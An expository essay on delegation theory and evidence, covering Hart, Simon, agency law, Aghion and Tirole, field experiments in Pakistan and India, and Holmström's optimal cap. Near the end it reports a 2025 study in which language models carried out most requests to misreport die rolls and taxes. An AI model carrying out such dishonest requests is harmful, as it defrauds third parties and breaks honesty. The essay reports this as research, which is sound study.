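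Hart gave two reasons for this. People who make rules do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and partly for that reason they have not settled exactly what they want. Until someone turns up with the toy car, nobody has had to weigh children's enjoyment against a quiet park. The person applying the rule can't find the rule-maker's decision about toy cars by studying the words more closely, because the rule-maker never made one. Similarly, the employer who asked for chairs may have no view on 200 sturdy stools with low backrests until the buyer finds them and asks.

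Adding rules helps only up to a point. "A chair must have a back" rules out plain stools but leaves unclear whether a ten-centimetre rail counts as a back. Hart observed that rules of interpretation cannot remove such doubts entirely, because they too contain general words that need interpreting. Immanuel Kant argued similarly in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that deciding whether a case falls under a rule takes judgment, and that applying a further rule for making that decision would also take judgment.

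This argument doesn't make every instruction doubtful. Hart stressed that general words have plain cases, and a buyer needs no further rule to see that a dining chair is a chair. Principals can also choose words with fewer unclear cases. An order for 200 units of a numbered model leaves almost nothing to interpret, but it is useless if the maker has discontinued the model.

Ordinary computer code avoids the regress in a different way. A program that buys anything in the catalogue category "chairs" applies its test without interpreting it. The people who wrote the program and filled in the catalogue have already made the judgments. If they listed chairs for dolls' houses in that category, the program will buy those too.

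### Agreeing to choose later

When parties cannot sensibly fix an action in advance, they can still agree on who will choose it and from which options. Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, used this idea to distinguish sales contracts from employment contracts. Under a sales contract, the worker promises a particular task for a price, whereas under an employment contract the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the task later from an agreed set.

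鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* ("How does an employment contract differ from a sales contract?"), goes through the model step by step. If the worker performs task *x* for wage *w*, the satisfaction of the employer and the worker is

S₁ = F₁(x) − a₁w and S₂ = F₂(x) + a₂w.

Here F₁ is the task's value to the employer, and F₂, which is zero or negative, is its burden on the worker. The positive numbers a₁ and a₂ express how much the employer and the worker, respectively, care about money. Each will sign only if they expect to do at least as well as without a contract. When they sign, they know only the probabilities of each task's possible values. Under a sales contract, they have to choose the task at signing, so they pick the one that looks best on average. Under an employment contract, the employer waits until the values are known and then chooses the task with the highest F₁ from the agreed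 set.

Suppose an employer hires a worker for Friday and there are two possible tasks. Task A is to set out the chairs, and task B is to phone round for replacements. The lorry is equally likely to be on time or late. Leaving aside the wage and the worker's burden, the tasks have these values:

| Arrangement | Lorry on time | Lorry late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix task A in advance | 10 | 2 | 6 |
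| Fix task B in advance | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Choose after hearing about the lorry | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is worth 4, and it would be worth less if there were less uncertainty, as would the call to supplier A. Simon derives a general result for two tasks whose values are independent and normally distributed. If the worker is indifferent between the tasks, the advantage of the employment contract grows as either value becomes more uncertain.

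The burden on the worker limits which tasks the contract should include. Suppose both parties value money equally, and the burden of phoning round is 9 greater for the worker than that of setting out chairs. When the lorry is late, the employer still orders the phoning, because it brings in 8 more and the wage is already fixed. Together they end up 1 worse off than if the worker had set out chairs. They would do better to leave phoning out of the contract, or to find a way for the employer to promise credibly to take the worker's interests into account. Simon thought a lasting relationship could support such a promise, since workers who trust their employer will accept a lower wage.

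Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, tested this trade-off in the laboratory. Two of their tasks, which resembled A and B, each produced a joint surplus of 160 in one state of the world and only 30 or 40 in the other. Fixing the better one in advance therefore gave an average surplus of 100, compared with 160 for choosing the right one later. A third task always earned the principal the most but was never efficient, because it cost the agent 130.

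In 98.2 percent of their employment offers, principals announced that they would not impose the third task. When the two sides could not recognize each other between periods, principals imposed it in roughly half of the cases anyway. Agents became wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40 percent. That share was more than 80 percent when people could recognize each other and build relationships. Flexibility was valuable in this experiment, but only to people who could trust whoever made the later choice. *Hierarchy and Protestant Ethic* (2026) interprets Simon's model as an investigation of social domination, against the usual view that it justifies hierarchy. The results from one-off encounters give the domination interpretation some support.

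In Simon's model, the employer makes the later choice and the worker obeys. This explains why a principal would postpone a decision, but not why the principal would leave it to the agent. Simon also considers contracts that leave some matters to the worker, which is worthwhile when the best choice is uncertain and the worker cares more about getting it right than the employer does. But the worker in this extension chooses to suit themselves, so it justifies letting workers decide when to take lunch but gives little reason to let them decide how to rescue Friday's opening.

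The case for letting the agent choose on the principal's behalf needs two more assumptions. The agent must learn about the circumstances sooner or more easily than the principal, as when the worker is at the hall and the employer is on a plane. The agent must also have some reason to choose what the principal would want. If the worker judges the lorry's progress correctly with probability *q* and picks the task that fits that judgment, the average value is 10q + 2(1 − q), which is more than the 6 from a fixed task only if *q* is above one half. If the worker knows exactly where the lorry is but always sets out chairs because he hates using the telephone, the average is still 6.

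### How agency law fills the gaps

Part of the reason for an agent to choose as its principal would want is legal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent may pick one without asking, because actual authority includes implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands the task to need.

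In a fuller version of the example, the principal allows up to $100 and wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who knows the mail has been unreliable lately and pays the extra $20 for UPS has probably acted reasonably and within their authority. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and may have to pay the $50 over the limit.

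In *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014), Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who served as reporter for the *Restatement of Agency (Third)*, describes the agent's duty as reading an instruction the way the principal would want at the time the agent acts. Suppose the principal tells the agent on Monday to send a document by overnight mail, and on Tuesday a storm grounds every cargo plane. A loyal agent who knows that the document must arrive by morning can no longer read the instruction as an order to drop it in the usual box. The agent should call the principal or, if that is impossible, perhaps send the document by van.

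The law gives agents wider authority in emergencies. *Chapter 21 Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, from a business law textbook, states that when circumstances are unforeseen and an agent cannot practicably reach the principal, the agent may do what is reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss. Its example is an American importer of French champagne during the Second World War. The importer's contract required it to report infringements of the producer's trademark and recommend a response. The contract did not authorize the importer to sue, and a court would not ordinarily have inferred that power. But a competitor was selling champagne with an infringing red stripe on the bottle while the producer was in occupied France, so the court allowed the importer to sue.

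These rules deal quite well with unforeseen events and unclear words without listing either, because they require the agent to use judgment and make the agent answer for using it unreasonably. Riedl and Desai note that the duty of loyalty is supposed to spare principals from spelling out everything an agent may and may not do. The duty establishes whose wishes count but not what they are, and "reasonable" has plenty of open texture of its own. Riedl and Desai also point out that the law disciplines human agents through liability and sometimes criminal penalties, neither of which can be imposed on software.

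### Could a powerful enough computer write the whole plan?

These difficulties may only reflect the limits of human principals. A computer can produce 349,525 instructions almost instantly, so a principal with enough computing power might be able to write the complete plan.

Some tasks can be planned completely. Noughts and crosses has fixed rules, and a player who follows a complete plan for it has nothing left to decide. Buying chairs is different because there is no fixed list of what the buyer might find. A plan that covers a supplier accepting, refusing, asking for more money or not answering does not cover one who offers to lend the chairs free in return for advertising in the hall. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) distinguishes two limits on rational choice, access to information and the capacity to compute, and more computing power relieves only the second.

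Unlimited storage and computing power would not be enough to plan the buyer's every action correctly. The computer could list an action for every string of characters that an email might contain, so that no email fell outside the plan. But to choose the right actions, it would have to know what each email implies about the world, including whether this particular clerk's "should be fine" means yes. It would also have to know what the employer wants in cases that the employer has never considered.

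A computer with an excellent model of suppliers, clerks and the employer's tastes might fill in the list well, but then the employer would have delegated the choices to the computer. Current AI agents already come close to this, because the rule they learned in training covers any text they can read, and the user wrote none of that rule. A complete plan can therefore exist even when the principal's instructions settle nothing beyond the order itself. Ginsberg mentions "think about your current situation and decide" as one action a table might prescribe. A plan with that entry is formally complete, but it leaves the decision to the agent.

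### Could a stated objective replace the plan?

The principal could instead state what the agent should maximize or minimize, without specifying the steps. "Get 200 chairs at the lowest total cost, counting a late delivery as a cost of 10,000" is one sentence, and it applies in all 349,525 situations. It can be this short because it leaves every step to the agent, which makes it a precise form of open delegation. If the objective were complete, there would usually be one best action given the evidence, but the agent would still have to find it on the spot, using facts that the principal doesn't have.

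A complete objective is also very hard to write. Riedl and Desai argue that it may be impossible to define an objective precisely in any environment as complex as the real world, just as it is impractical to list every constraint on the agent's behaviour. They mention a shopping program that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They suggest that telling such a program to buy at the best cost doesn't solve the problem, because in a shortage caused by bird flu it must weigh a high price against going without a staple food. The objective would have to specify how much is worth paying to avoid having no eggs. Most shoppers have never worked that out, for the same reason that Hart's rule-makers had no policy on toy cars.

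Developers try to reduce this problem by training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Riedl and Desai expect this to help because a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at inferring what a request leaves out. Even with this improvement, the agent still decides how to fill the gaps. Training may teach a model that most people would refuse to pay $31.43 for a dozen eggs, but the model may still lack the information that this user has promised to bake a wedding cake by Saturday.

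## Why do principals give up control on purpose, and does it pay?

Principals also hand over decisions they could have kept. An employer who knows all the suppliers and has time to choose one may still leave the choice to the buyer. Principals usually do this to save attention, use the agent's knowledge, act quickly or encourage initiative.

Attention is the easiest to put a price on. Suppose furnishing the hall involves forty small decisions, each of which would take the employer fifteen minutes to make well. If the employer's time is worth 100 an hour, making them all costs 1,000. If a buyer makes them alone and poor choices cost the employer 600, delegating is cheaper, and the 600 is a residual loss worth accepting.

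Delegation also lets the buyer use information that only the buyer has, such as which warehouse needs clearing by Thursday, and it saves time when a seller offers 200 chairs at half price until noon.

A less obvious reason to delegate is that it encourages initiative. A buyer who expects the employer to make the final choice has little reason to visit warehouses. How much the agent learns therefore depends partly on who will decide, so a principal who keeps every decision may have less information to work with.

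### A model of formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned this idea into the standard economic model of delegation. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board of directors. Top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

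In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one project or none, choosing from at least three that look alike at first. For the employer and the buyer, these might be offers from different suppliers. The principal would earn a profit of B from their favourite project, and the agent would get a private benefit of b from theirs, such as an easier week, useful experience or a chance to show skill.

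Two congruence parameters, α and β, describe how closely these interests align. The principal can expect αB if the agent's favourite goes ahead, and the agent can expect βb if the principal's favourite does. Both parameters are above 0 and at most 1. When α is 1, the principal loses nothing by letting an informed agent choose. The lower α is, the more the principal loses.

The principal and the agent can each investigate the projects, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Raising these probabilities takes effort, which costs the principal k(E) and the agent c(e), and each further increase costs more than the last. The agent receives a fixed wage, so the agent's only reward for finding a good project is the private benefit.

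Which project goes ahead depends on who is informed and who has formal authority.

| Who is informed | Principal has formal authority | Agent has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Principal's favourite | Agent's favourite |
| Only the principal | Principal's favourite | Principal's favourite |
| Only the agent | Agent's favourite | Agent's favourite |
| Neither | No project | No project |

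Formal authority changes the choice only when both parties are informed. If only the agent is informed, the agent's favourite project goes ahead even though the principal could refuse it. The principal approves it because it is worth αB on average, while doing nothing earns zero. Picking a project at random would be worse than doing nothing, because some projects would do so much harm. Suppose two suppliers out of ten are reliable and the other eight would keep the deposit and vanish. An employer who doesn't know which are which should accept the buyer's proposal, even if the buyer probably chose that supplier because he likes its sales staff. The buyer then has real authority without formal authority.

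This reasoning assumes that the agent's favourite project never costs the principal money. Aghion and Tirole also consider a project that would, and in that case formal authority is useful even to an uninformed principal. If the agent can prove facts about the projects, the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful one.

The expected payoffs follow from the table of outcomes.

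| | Principal keeps formal authority | Principal delegates it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − k(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − k(E) |
| Agent's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e) |

The principal's payoff from keeping authority has three parts. With probability E the principal is informed and earns B. With probability (1 − E)e only the agent is informed, and the principal approves a proposal worth αB. The principal pays for the investigation in every case.

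### Why attention discourages initiative

The agent investigates up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it is expected to bring in. Differentiating the agent's two payoffs with respect to e gives the conditions

c′(e) = (1 − E)b if the principal keeps formal authority, and

c′(e) = (1 − βE)b if the principal delegates it.

Here c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, which rises with e. When the principal keeps authority, the agent's findings matter only if the principal has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. If the principal investigates more closely, the agent's work is used less often, so the agent does less of it.

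Under delegation, an informed agent always gets b. An uninformed agent can still follow the advice of an informed principal, which is worth Eβb on average, so the agent gains b − Eβb from being informed. Delegation makes the agent work harder whenever β is below 1, because this gain is then larger than (1 − E)b, the gain without delegation.

To see the sizes involved, let the principal be informed half the time, so that E = 0.5. Let B = 1, b = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and let effort cost the agent e²/2, so that c′(e) is simply e. If the principal keeps authority, the agent chooses

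e = (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4.

If the principal delegates, the agent chooses

e = (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.6.

The principal earns 0.5 + 0.2α by keeping authority and 0.2 + 0.6α by delegating, excluding k(E), which is the same in both cases. The two amounts are equal when α is 0.75, and the principal earns more by delegating when α is higher.

| α | Principal keeps authority | Principal delegates |
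|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The advantage comes entirely from the agent's extra effort. If e stayed at 0.4, delegating would earn the principal 0.3 + 0.4α, which is never more than 0.5 + 0.2α.

But a principal does not always want extra effort from an agent with formal authority. When the agent becomes informed, the principal gets αB for certain. When the agent stays uninformed, the principal has a chance E of earning B because the agent follows the principal's advice. If α is below E, the principal would prefer the agent to stay uninformed. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect principals to keep decisions about activities they know well from experience, such as a company's core business.

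The assumption that E is fixed fits a principal who already has such experience. In the full model, the principal also chooses E, and k′(E) equals (1 − αe)B if the principal keeps authority and (1 − e)B if the principal delegates. A principal who delegates investigates less, which saves attention but gives up even more control.

Attention can hurt a principal even when it requires no resources. In this example, the agent is the same, α is 0.9, and the principal keeps formal authority while E varies.

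| Probability that the principal is informed (E) | Agent's effort (e) | Principal's payoff before the cost of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.655 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.680 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.795 |

An employer who learns the facts half the time does worse here than one who never looks, because the buyer then finds much less. Close attention is worthwhile only when the employer learns the facts often enough to do without the buyer's help.

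The buyer has no reason to believe an employer who promises not to look, because whatever effort the buyer makes, the employer gains by knowing a little more. Aghion and Tirole observe that an employer can't solve this by promising to play golf, but can solve it by having too much to do. In their model, the best number of subordinates is always more than the employer can properly supervise. The last subordinate would not be worth the attention they require if everyone's behaviour stayed the same, but adding them spreads the employer's attention more thinly, which encourages the others to show initiative.

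In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal's attention discourages effort because the agent is looking for good options and may not get to use them. But watching an agent doesn't necessarily make the agent behave worse. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of cheating, in which both parties know beforehand what counts as wrong. For example, an employer who checks more receipts will probably get fewer false ones.

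### What principals keep and what they give away

The agent's willingness to share information also depends on who has formal authority. Suppose the buyer knows something that would make it easier for the employer to investigate, such as which suppliers are worth considering. If the employer has formal authority, the buyer can expect βb when the employer is informed and eb when the employer is not, so the buyer shares the information only if β is greater than e. In the worked case β is 0.5 and e is 0.4, so the buyer would share it, but would withhold it if β were 0.3. In this model, a buyer with formal authority loses nothing when the employer is well informed, and gains from good advice.

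Delegation can also make a job more attractive. In the worked case it raises the agent's payoff from 0.28 to 0.38, so the agent might accept a lower wage. Considering this motive alone, Aghion and Tirole find that the principal should keep the decisions for which the principal's stake is large relative to the agent's. The principal's stake is B(1 − α), the amount the principal loses when the agent's favourite replaces the principal's. The agent's stake is b(1 − β), the amount the agent loses in the opposite case.

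This fits some familiar practices. Employers usually let people choose their own clothes and hairstyles, which matter much more to the employee than to the firm. Companies often leave purchasing and manufacturing to their divisions but keep advertising and bargaining with unions at headquarters, because one division's choices there affect the others. Aghion and Tirole offer these as plausible illustrations and say conclusive evidence would need more thorough studies.

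Urgency gives agents real authority even when the principal keeps the right to decide. Suppose the hall is opening for a festival and will earn 100 a day with the best chairs or, on average, 80 a day with the buyer's favourites. Checking the buyer's proposal always reveals the best chairs, but it keeps the hall shut for two days. For a five-day festival, approving at once earns 400 on average and checking first earns 300. For a twenty-day festival, approving at once earns 1,600 on average and checking first earns 1,800. The employer earns more on average by approving without checking if the festival lasts less than ten days.

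Good performance measures have a similar effect. During the 1980s, General Electric ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little attention from headquarters. But headquarters was heavily involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where new and uncertain products made bonuses harder to design. Aghion and Tirole argue that a manager with a good bonus scheme tries harder to find profitable projects, so headquarters has less reason to check those projects.

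### Purchasing officers in Punjab

A large experiment in Pakistan tested what happens when officials who buy goods need less approval. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, a province of 110 million people. Each government office has a procurement officer, who buys supplies such as pens, printing paper and cleaning products. Before the supplier gets paid, the officer must send the paperwork to the Accountant General, a separate federal agency that can demand more documents and delay the payment.

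In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned the offices of about 600 officers in 26 districts to four groups. The first group received more autonomy. Each officer got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) to spend without prior approval, and a checklist limited the documents the Accountant General could demand for other purchases. Officers in the second group could earn bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. The third group got both the autonomy and the chance to earn bonuses, and the fourth got neither.

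To compare prices fairly, the researchers studied about 21,000 purchases of 25 simple goods. They had the officers record details such as the exact type of each item in an online system, and visited offices at random to check the entries.

Autonomy cut prices by about 9 percent, with no sign that officers bought worse goods or different quantities. Bonuses alone cut prices by about 3 percent, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Both effects depended on the monitor. Bandiera and colleagues treated a monitor as worse if the local Accountant General's office approved a larger share of purchases in the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets were about to lapse. Autonomy made no difference where this share was low, but cut prices by up to 20 percent where it was high. Bonuses alone cut prices by about 6 percent where the share was low and had no effect where it was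 highest.

Bandiera and colleagues explain this with a model in which officers and monitors can each be well aligned with the public interest, or badly aligned because they are corrupt or lazy. A lazy monitor raises prices because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. The prices below are illustrative and come from the paper, with the lowest possible price set at 100.

| | Good monitor | Bad monitor | No monitor |
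|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Bad officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A good monitor lowers the price by 10 when the officer is bad, but a bad monitor raises it by 35 when the officer is good. If half the officers are bad, the average price is 111.5 without monitors, 106.5 if all the monitors are good, and 136.5 if all the monitors are bad. In this example, approval in advance therefore lowers the average price only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad.

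Some evidence also suggests that autonomy encourages initiative. Under bad monitors, officers with autonomy spent more time on purchasing. By the researchers' rough calculation, the extra time accounts for 62 percent of autonomy's effect on prices.

Still, the experiment is only a partial test of Aghion and Tirole's argument. It moved authority from one government agent, the monitor, to another, the officer, while the principal in the model gives up their own authority. The cash also remained subject to audit after the end of the year. The researchers thought of separating good monitors from bad ones during the experiment and had not included this in their published plan, so that finding is less certain than the average saving of 9 percent. Pens are also easy to compare, and an officer choosing a hospital's software could more easily choose badly without anyone noticing.

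### Factory inspections in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a pollution control board chooses which factories to inspect. Giving inspectors this choice invites corruption, and assigning inspections at random would remove that opportunity. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studies what the board would lose by doing so.

With the board's cooperation, they doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist carried out the inspections, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on social policy.

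The factories in this group complied only slightly better with pollution limits than the others, despite receiving twice as many visits. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits were poorly targeted, since they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When the board decided where to inspect, it concentrated on the suspected worst offenders. Half the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten.

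To see how much such targeting can matter, suppose that 10 of 100 factories are very dirty, and that an inspection reduces pollution by 10 tonnes at a dirty factory and by 1 tonne at any other. A regulator that visits 20 factories at random will reach two dirty ones on average and cut pollution by 38 tonnes. If its hunches are good enough that half of the 20 visits are to dirty factories, it will cut pollution by 110 tonnes.

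Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the board's behaviour, and calculate that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. A 2014 version of the work, which drew on 10,000 interactions between factories and the regulator, reported a related estimate. The average inspection in the group with extra visits cost factories about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to find an extreme polluter.

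The threefold difference comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. It also shows only that the board's judgment was better than chance. The researchers found that the board had poor information about pollution, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A rule based on good measurements might have chosen factories better than the board did.

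### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, compared hiring managers' judgment with the results of an online test. They studied 15 firms that introduced the test to help hire people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. It covered skills, personality and fit for the job, and rated each applicant green (the best), yellow or red. Managers received the ratings but didn't have to follow them.

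After the firms introduced the test, the people they hired stayed about 25 percent longer, allowing for differences between places and periods. This mattered because the firms paid for weeks of training, yet half of all employees left within 99 days.

The researchers then examined data on 91,000 people hired by 445 managers to see how the managers used their freedom. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made.

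Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar applicants and found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed in the job for about 6 or 7 percent less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something that the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people. It therefore seems that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

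The researchers found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which could have made up for shorter stays. They had output figures for about a quarter of the people hired. They also compared people hired as exceptions with better rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired later. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds. Those passed over for yellow applicants stayed only 4 percent longer than the yellows, with a wide margin of error.

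The study was observational, since nobody assigned discretion to the managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers. If three green applicants turned down a job before a yellow one accepted it, the data would show exceptions the manager never chose to make. Hoffman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing managers at the same location and looking separately at cases with plenty of green applicants, but they can't eliminate it.

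The hiring study and the Gujarat study are compatible because they compare judgment with different alternatives. The pollution board did better than a lottery, while many hiring managers did worse than a test built from data on thousands of earlier workers. The value of an agent's discretion to a principal therefore depends on the best available rule, and also on the task. For example, Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that did not show up in CVs or other numerical measures.

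The study also does not show that firms should forbid exceptions, since some managers may have useful knowledge. A firm could allow each manager a limited number of exceptions. This would be a simple delegation set, the set of actions from which the principal lets the agent choose.

### Keeping authority when it costs money

Many people don't like delegating, even when it would earn them more. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had students in Zurich play a version of Aghion and Tirole's model for money. A principal and an agent had to select one of 36 cards on a screen. One card lay face up and was worth 10 points to each of them. Of the other 35, one was worth 40 to the principal, another was worth 40 to the agent, and 33 were worth nothing.

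At the start of each round, the principal could give the agent the authority to choose a card. Each player could then buy a chance of seeing all the cards, at a price that rose steeply with the size of the chance. The player without authority then recommended a card to the other, who made the choice.

In some versions of the game, the agent's favourite card was worth 35 points to the principal, 25 more than the 10 available anyway. The largest possible gain was 30, so α was about 0.83 and the principal should delegate. In other versions the card was worth only 20 points, so α was about 0.33 and the principal should keep authority. Principals came close to this prediction when they were supposed to keep authority, but they delegated only about 40 percent of the time when they were supposed to.

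The theoretical loss from this reluctance was small. If both players had made the efforts the theory predicts, delegating would have raised the principal's average earnings from 23.3 points to 24.0 in one version and to 25.6 in another. The actual loss was larger because players with authority worked harder than predicted, and between 30 and 50 percent of those without it made no effort, although a little effort cost little and would nearly always have raised their earnings.

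Fehr and colleagues find evidence that principals kept authority because they disliked being overruled, not because they expected agents to be lazy. Principals guessed the agents' effort fairly accurately, and delegating would usually have paid according to those guesses. A principal who had delegated earned the same from the agent's favourite card whether or not the principal had seen the cards. Yet principals who had seen them, and then watched the agent choose a different card than they would have, were less likely to delegate in the next round. Principals also delegated more often in a version of the experiment where they could never see the cards, and so could never be overruled, even though delegation was less profitable there.

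Regret may be part of the explanation, because a principal who knew where the better card was can easily think they should have kept the right to pick it. People may also simply value being in charge. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) note that philosophers, psychologists and economists have long suggested that some decision rights may be valuable for their own sake.

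The experiment supports Aghion and Tirole's model in other respects. Effort and delegation changed in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed, and principals who had learned nothing followed the agent's recommendation 94 percent of the time. The subordinates' idleness even suggests that authority affects initiative more than the model predicts. This effect differs from the "hidden costs of control", in which people become less generous towards a principal who restricts them, because these subordinates gave up money they could have earned themselves.

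### Delegating to escape blame

A principal may also delegate an unpleasant decision so that someone else will seem responsible for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let people divide money fairly, divide it unfairly, or delegate the choice to someone else. Those who lost out could then punish the others. When the delegate chose the unfair division, much of the punishment shifted from the person who had delegated to the delegate, which gave people a strong reason to delegate.

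People may also want to avoid blaming themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) investigated this with software agents in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others instructed a program to report for them by writing a rule for each of the six possible rolls, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

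| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example reports | About 50% |
| Setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant must enter something like "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, the participant can ask for profit without specifying any false reports. Köbis and colleagues argue that this lets people cheat with less guilt. If so, open delegation spares the principal from thinking about the steps as well as from specifying them. But writing six false rules also takes more effort than moving a dial, so vagueness may not explain the whole difference.

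The results show that people cheat more when they delegate vaguely, but not that they delegate in order to cheat. In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose between using the program and reporting the rolls themselves. About half delegated whichever method was offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected delegation to be more common with the vaguer methods.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. In the die game, there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a second game, participants had to declare their earnings and pay a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 83 percent of the money and human agents 85 percent.

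The agents' responses differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and about 60 percent in the tax game. Adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, and general reminders about honesty reduced it less. A principal who wants an agent to cheat may therefore get more cheating from a compliant program than from a person. But after trying the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

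## How much freedom should the agent be given, and in what form?

Principals rarely give their agents complete freedom. An employer might set a maximum price, list three approved models, or explain what the hall is for and trust the buyer to choose well. How tight such limits should be depends mainly on how far the agent's preferences differ from the principal's and how much the principal doesn't know.

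### Holmström's delegation problem

The economist Bengt Holmström posed the question formally in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, the principal cannot observe the circumstances, while the agent can but is biased. The principal also cannot pay the agent according to the action chosen, so the only tool is a delegation set, a set of permitted actions that the principal fixes in advance and the agent picks from.

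Ruling out payments fits many real cases, though it sounds artificial. *Delegation and Discretion* (Armstrong, 1995) considers a government that thinks judges are too lenient. Rewarding judges for their sentencing record might also change how they rule on disputed points of law, which nobody is measuring, so governments tend to limit the sentences judges can give instead.

Armstrong uses speed limits to show the trade-off. A government can vary the limit by type of road, but not by the weather, the traffic or the driver's skill. Drivers know all of these, but some are reckless. A limit restrains the reckless ones and also slows careful drivers on an empty road.

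In the standard version of Holmström's problem, the state *s* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal wants the action *a* to equal *s* and has a loss of (a − s)². The agent wants the action to equal s + b, where *b* is the agent's bias. Both want a higher action when *s* is higher, so the principal can benefit from using the agent's knowledge of *s*.

Suppose the right amount for the employer to spend on chairs is between 10,000 and 20,000, depending on what the buyer finds in the market. The buyer likes good furniture and would always spend 2,500 more than the employer wants. If 10,000 corresponds to s = 0 and 20,000 to s = 1, the bias is 0.25. Because the loss is squared, an error of 2,000 is four times as bad as an error of 1,000.

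### The best cap

An employer who fixes the amount in advance does best with 15,000, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. A buyer with complete freedom always overspends by 2,500, for a loss of b², or 0.063. The employer can do better than either by limiting the buyer to a range. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the best range in the standard case as the interval from b to 1 − b, for any bias b up to 0.5. The buyer never wants less than b, so in practice the rule is a cap at 1 − b, here 17,500.

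| Right amount for the employer | Amount the buyer would like | Amount the buyer spends | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2,500 too much |
| 15,000 | 17,500 | 17,500 | 2,500 too much |
| 16,500 | 19,000 | 17,500 | 1,000 too much |
| 17,500 | 20,000 | 17,500 | None |
| 20,000 | 22,500 | 17,500 | 2,500 too little |

The expected loss has two parts. In states below 1 − 2b the agent gets their own way, and the loss is b². In higher states the agent spends up to the cap, and the error *u* runs evenly from b too much to b too little. The total is

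(1 − 2b)b² + ∫₋ᵦᵇ u² du = b² − 4b³/3,

where the integral runs from −b to b.

| Bias | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.4, the buyer is worth employing only under a cap, because full freedom would be worse than a fixed amount. At 0.5, the cap is 15,000 and the buyer always wants at least that much, so discretion is no better than a fixed amount.

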